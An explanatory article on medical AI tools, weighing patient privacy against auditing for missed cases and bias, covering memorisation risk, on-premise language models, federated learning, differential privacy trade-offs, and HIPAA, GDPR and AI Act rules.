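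Silent copies can't show whether alerts help patients. Testing that would require randomly assigning some hospitals or wards to receive the alerts and others to go without, then counting deaths among all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis. Neither of the 2026 studies of Epic's second version measured its effect on deaths.

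## How much patient data the safeguards may use

Auditing a tool for missed cases, or following it for two or three years, requires keeping records on everyone it scored, including the people it cleared. Reviewers have to link each score to what happened to that patient later, so the records can't be anonymous while the audit lasts. They also need patients' age, sex and ethnicity to check for bias. But privacy rules favour collecting less data, showing it to fewer people and deleting it sooner.

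A careless data retention policy can make the tool less safe. Suppose a clinic keeps the interviews of patients it treats but after 30 days deletes those of patients it cleared, because it no longer needs them for care. If a cleared patient goes into hospital with severe depression in the third month, nobody can find out why the tool missed her.

### What these tools can give away

A recorded interview is hard to anonymise. Removing the name leaves the voice and face, and a transcript without names may still include details that together identify the patient, such as a job, a small town and a divorce.

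Voice and video are the most identifying data, but they may also be the least useful. SIGMA, the depression model by Tang and colleagues, reached an agreement score of 0.746 from the transcript alone and 0.762 with voice and video added. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the text-only model's scores across training runs, which was 0.039. Voice alone scored 0.002 and video alone 0.016, about as good as predicting the average for every patient.

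Earlier studies got better results from voice recordings, and the team attributes part of the difference to a technical fault. Software pads short interviews with zeros to make them all the same length, and a model that processes the padding learns how long each person talked. Interview length alone gives an agreement score of 0.141, and voice or video models that process the padding reach about 0.2.

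SIGMA didn't work on the raw recordings, and a model that did might extract more information from them. The text-only version also needed the recording to tell the participant from the interviewer, and its score fell to 0.710 without that step. But a clinic could transcribe the interview, separate the speakers and delete the recording the same day.

A trained model can also reveal patient information. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the developers trained the model only on patients of an addiction clinic, knowing that a person's record was included is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

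Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model that continues a patient's record from its first entries. They counted a sensitive diagnosis as revealed if the model predicted it in more than 30% of its attempts. Given only basic facts such as age and sex, the model never passed that threshold. Given the first 50 entries, it passed the threshold for a mental health diagnosis in 202 patients. About 72% of those predictions were correct, but they identified only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. A test of whether a patient's record had been in the training data found nothing significant. Someone who already had part of a patient's record could therefore learn more from the model than someone who knew only basic facts.

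Much of this was ordinary medical reasoning, such as suspecting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. But for a 48-year-old who had been to the emergency department with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts, with nothing else in the record to suggest it. A receptionist who saw that prediction on a screen would be reading something she had no need to know, and it might be false, whether it came from a memorized patient record or a guess.

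Patient records can also leave the clinic. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, ran on an OpenAI model that clinics can't download, so what the officers typed had to go to outside computers. The contract with the provider determines how long the provider keeps the text and whether it may train models on it.

### Keeping the model inside the hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels avoids this by running a language model on its own servers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the hospital's Epic record system that summarises records, finds information, drafts notes and suggests diagnoses. After a pilot with 28 doctors, 1,028 staff and students held 14,910 conversations with it in about five months.

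When a doctor opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token for that user and patient, so the assistant can fetch only what the doctor may already read. It retrieves up to 20 of the hospital's own documents about the patient, with a limit of 50,000 characters. The system logs every access. Before launch, the hospital confirmed in a data protection impact assessment that no patient data would leave its infrastructure.

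The server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for other projects, and Griot and colleagues think smaller models could run on equipment costing under $50,000. A hospital that runs models on its own equipment can use only those it can download, and has to test each update itself. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to Saint-Luc's at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany.

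Limiting the data can reduce accuracy. When doctors rated an answer badly, their most common reason was that it left something out. The team could explain only one omission, which happened because a fault had kept pathology results from the model. A deliberate limit on documents could have the same effect.

Protecting patients' anonymity also weakened the audit, which is the more serious drawback. The team sorted the pilot conversations by the user's first message and an automatically generated title, without reading the model's answers. Doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, 22 of them negatively, and they rated answers even less often after the wider launch. They reported one invented fact, but with so few ratings the true number could be much higher.

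The hospital could estimate how often the AI makes serious errors without sending patient data outside. Doctors who already have access to the records could review 300 randomly chosen answers within the hospital's own system. If six contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

Running a model on local servers also doesn't control what it reveals to people inside the hospital. The one fact the model invented was that a patient was a candidate for palliative care. Nobody had written this down, but the doctor in charge said the team was considering it. A student who opened the same record could have read it before the family knew.

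### Training together without pooling records

Federated learning lets hospitals build a model together without moving patient records out of any hospital. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines these changes and sends the updated model back for another round of training.

Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, simulated federated learning with 466,351 admissions to one American hospital, treating five care units as separate hospitals. The best of five federated methods predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.929 for a model trained on the pooled records. Its AUROC was 0.902 in the emergency department but 0.809 in a small medical unit. The test data for labour and delivery contained only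 one death, too few to measure how well the model worked there.

The way the server combines the updates can also damage calibration. With one method, the AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.82 to 0.89 over 50 rounds, while the log loss, which penalizes confident wrong probabilities, more than tripled. Hospitals tracking only the AUROC would have missed that the probabilities were getting worse.

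Federated learning doesn't hide patients completely. Attackers can partly reconstruct training data from the updates, so developers often add differential privacy.

### The privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a calculation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ by one record, and $M$ a training procedure with some randomness in it. For every set of possible results $O$,

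$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, usually below one divided by the number of records.

The usual method is DP-SGD. At each training step, the software works out how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size to that size, sums the changes, and adds random noise. Each step uses some of the privacy budget.

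Suppose an attacker thinks a patient's record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the model can raise that 50% to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise five findings on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table shows the limit beside their results, with AUROCs averaged over the collections.

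| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Most certain the attacker can be | AUROC, model first trained on other chest X-rays | AUROC, model first trained on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.821 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.826 | 0.701 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.828 | 0.720 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.830 | 0.726 |
| No privacy | 100% | 0.871 | 0.846 |

A privacy budget of 9 guarantees very little protection in the worst case, though real attacks usually succeed far less than it allows. For the model already trained on chest X-rays, most of the performance loss came from using differential privacy at all. Tightening the budget from 9 to 1 added only about 0.009 to that loss, so a hospital that has accepted the initial loss may as well take the stronger protection.

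Privacy protection reduces accuracy more for other kinds of data. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that imaging models often stay useful at a privacy budget near 10, while budgets near 1 often cause large losses. Accuracy fell from 99% to 88% at a budget of 0.9 in one study of speech disorders, and from 69% to 43% at a budget of 3 in one study of skin photographs. Some developers choose weak protection to avoid such losses. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a federated heart-risk model whose developers chose a budget of about 13.4 so that noise wouldn't make the model miss patients at risk.

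The budget may also protect patients less than it appears to. It applies to one image in the X-ray study and one admission in Tertulino's, so the total for a patient with five admissions could be up to five times the stated budget. Tertulino also created artificial patients by blending real ones, so one record can affect several training examples.

### Effects on calibration and small groups

Adding differential privacy to Tertulino's best federated model barely changed its AUROC, from 0.898 to 0.896, but it moved the cut-off that best balanced precision and sensitivity. Per 1,000 admissions with about 20 deaths, the original model would flag 40 patients, including 9 who died, and the private model would flag 96, including 13 who died. Some hospitals would welcome flagging four more of the patients who died, but their staff would have more than twice as many patients to review. Training also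 took about four times as long.

Evidence on calibration is mixed. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports higher calibration error with every private method, especially at strict privacy budgets, but it used images of handwritten digits. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* used British health records to study asthma attacks. Its private models had worse Brier scores and did little better than guessing at the strictest budgets.

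In the X-ray study, by contrast, calibration improved. The best model's expected calibration error fell from 0.172 without privacy to 0.084 at a privacy budget of 1. This probably reflects problems with the original model more than a benefit of privacy. The original model's Brier score was 0.146, worse than the 0.127 of a private model that had learned almost nothing (AUROC 0.52). Ordinary recalibration might have removed much of the calibration error, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues don't report a comparison after recalibrating both versions.

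Privacy protections can also reduce a model's performance more for some patients than for others, because the model learns about small groups from few records, which noise obscures first. In the X-ray study, a privacy budget of 1 lowered the best model's AUROC by 0.051 overall and by 0.059 in the worst-served group, usually people aged 70 or over. But the review by Mohammadi and colleagues cites a study in which the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was, not on group size. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov and Novruzova, 2026) found that both the protection and its downsides were unevenly distributed, which averages conceal.

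The noise affects audits too, if a hospital wants to publish their results with a privacy guarantee. Suppose it reports the share $q$ of ill patients whom the tool missed in a group of $n$ ill patients. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives approximate standard errors from chance and from the privacy noise:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon n}$$

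With 30 ill patients and a miss rate of 40%, chance gives an error of about 9 percentage points. A privacy budget of 1 adds noise of about 5 points, which the hospital could accept. But breakdowns by age, sex and ethnicity include the same patients, so they have to share the budget. If ten breakdowns split a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the noise rises to 47 points.

Querying a model trained with DP-SGD does not use up more of the privacy budget, because the guarantee covers anything people later do with the finished model without going back to the patients' records. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that each query runs the budget down, which is wrong for such a model. New calculations on the same patients' records, including recalibration and subgroup audits, do use the budget if their results leave the protected setting. A team that audits inside the hospital and keeps the results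 there does not need to add noise to them.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals use identifiable records without patients' permission for "health care operations", which include quality assessment and improvement, such as an audit of missed sepsis cases. If the audit's main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge, it counts as research, and the hospital normally needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Staff may use only the minimum information necessary for the audit, and a vendor that handles identifiable records for the hospital must sign a contract to protect them.

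HIPAA doesn't apply to records that a hospital has properly de-identified. One way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints, full-face photographs and all dates more precise than the year. An auditor checking whether a sepsis alert came before the antibiotics would then need times given as hours since admission. Alternatively, the hospital can share a "limited data set", which keeps dates, under an agreement on its use. Ethnicity isn't one of the 18 identifiers, so de-identified records can include it for bias checks. HIPAA generally requires the patient's authorisation to use a therapist's separately kept notes on counselling sessions, even for a quality audit. It doesn't cover many of the wellness apps that people use on their own.

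The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data and data about ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Hospitals can use exceptions for managing health services, ensuring the quality and safety of care and medical devices, or research. These exceptions largely depend on EU or national law, so the same audit may need different legal grounds in Belgium and Germany. Hospitals can also ask patients for explicit consent, but the audit would then leave out everyone who refused. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to patients, but the records are still personal data for the hospital that holds the key to the codes.

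The EU's AI Act specifically allows makers of high-risk systems to process sensitive attributes to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, wouldn't do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions suit a one-off check better than yearly monitoring, for which a hospital may need the same attributes again.

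Leaving group membership out of a model wouldn't make it fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports simulations in which models without access to group membership were miscalibrated for some groups when the same symptoms meant different risks in different groups. Adding group membership fixed this. Correcting a model's predictions for particular groups also requires knowing which patients belong to them. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a use of multicalibration that does this for every group with at least 0.1% of the patients.

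### Designs that serve both aims

A depression clinic could meet most of both demands by treating its records differently according to what they are for:

- Delete voice and video once the software has separated the speakers and staff have checked a sample of transcripts.
- Keep each patient's transcript, score and model version under a code, with the key held by a separate team that links in later diagnoses and admissions.
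- Set one retention period for flagged and unflagged patients, long enough for missed cases to come to light.
- Store ethnicity and other sensitive attributes where only the auditors can read them, unless the model needs them as inputs.
- Show the score only to staff who will act on it.

Small hospitals can combine their audit results without sharing patient records. A shared observed-to-expected ratio requires only each hospital's observed and expected totals. Hospitals can also share counts of missed cases by group, but a count of one could identify somebody, so they should merge very small groups or add noise to the counts.

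When a cut-off has to draw on data from several sites, protecting privacy can have only a modest effect on performance. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tested conformal prediction with noise added before any data left their source. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the right answer 91.7% to 95.2% of the time. Exceeding the target is safer than missing it, but larger sets give staff more patients to review. *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) found that training and calibration must share the same privacy budget. At a budget of 0.5, allocating more of it to training gave smaller sets even though the cut-off became noisier.

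Developers can also reduce the noise by training fewer parameters. In the X-ray study, training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network roughly halved the loss at a budget of 1 on the two collections tested.

Nobody has yet combined these pieces for a severity score. A useful study would train one triage or depression model without privacy protection and with privacy budgets of 10, 3 and 1, then recalibrate every version on the same local patients. It would report missed cases in each group at a fixed number of alerts, and how often membership attacks succeeded. For voice and video, researchers would need to repeat SIGMA's comparison with models that work on raw recordings and with far more than 56 test interviews. They should also count how many people decline an interview because it is recorded, since the tool can't help those people.
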